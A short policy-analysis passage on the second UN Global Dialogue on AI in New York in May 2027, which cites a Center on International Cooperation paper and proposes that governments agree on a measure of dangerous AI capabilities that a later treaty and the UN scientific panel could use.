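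The second UN Global Dialogue on AI is due in New York on May 3–4, 2027. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also lead talks on "common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Those talks will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy that September. If governments used the talks to agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities, a later treaty could base its thresholds on that measure. Governments would be choosing the measure before they knew which country it would restrain, and the UN's scientific panel on AI could revise it as the technology changed.
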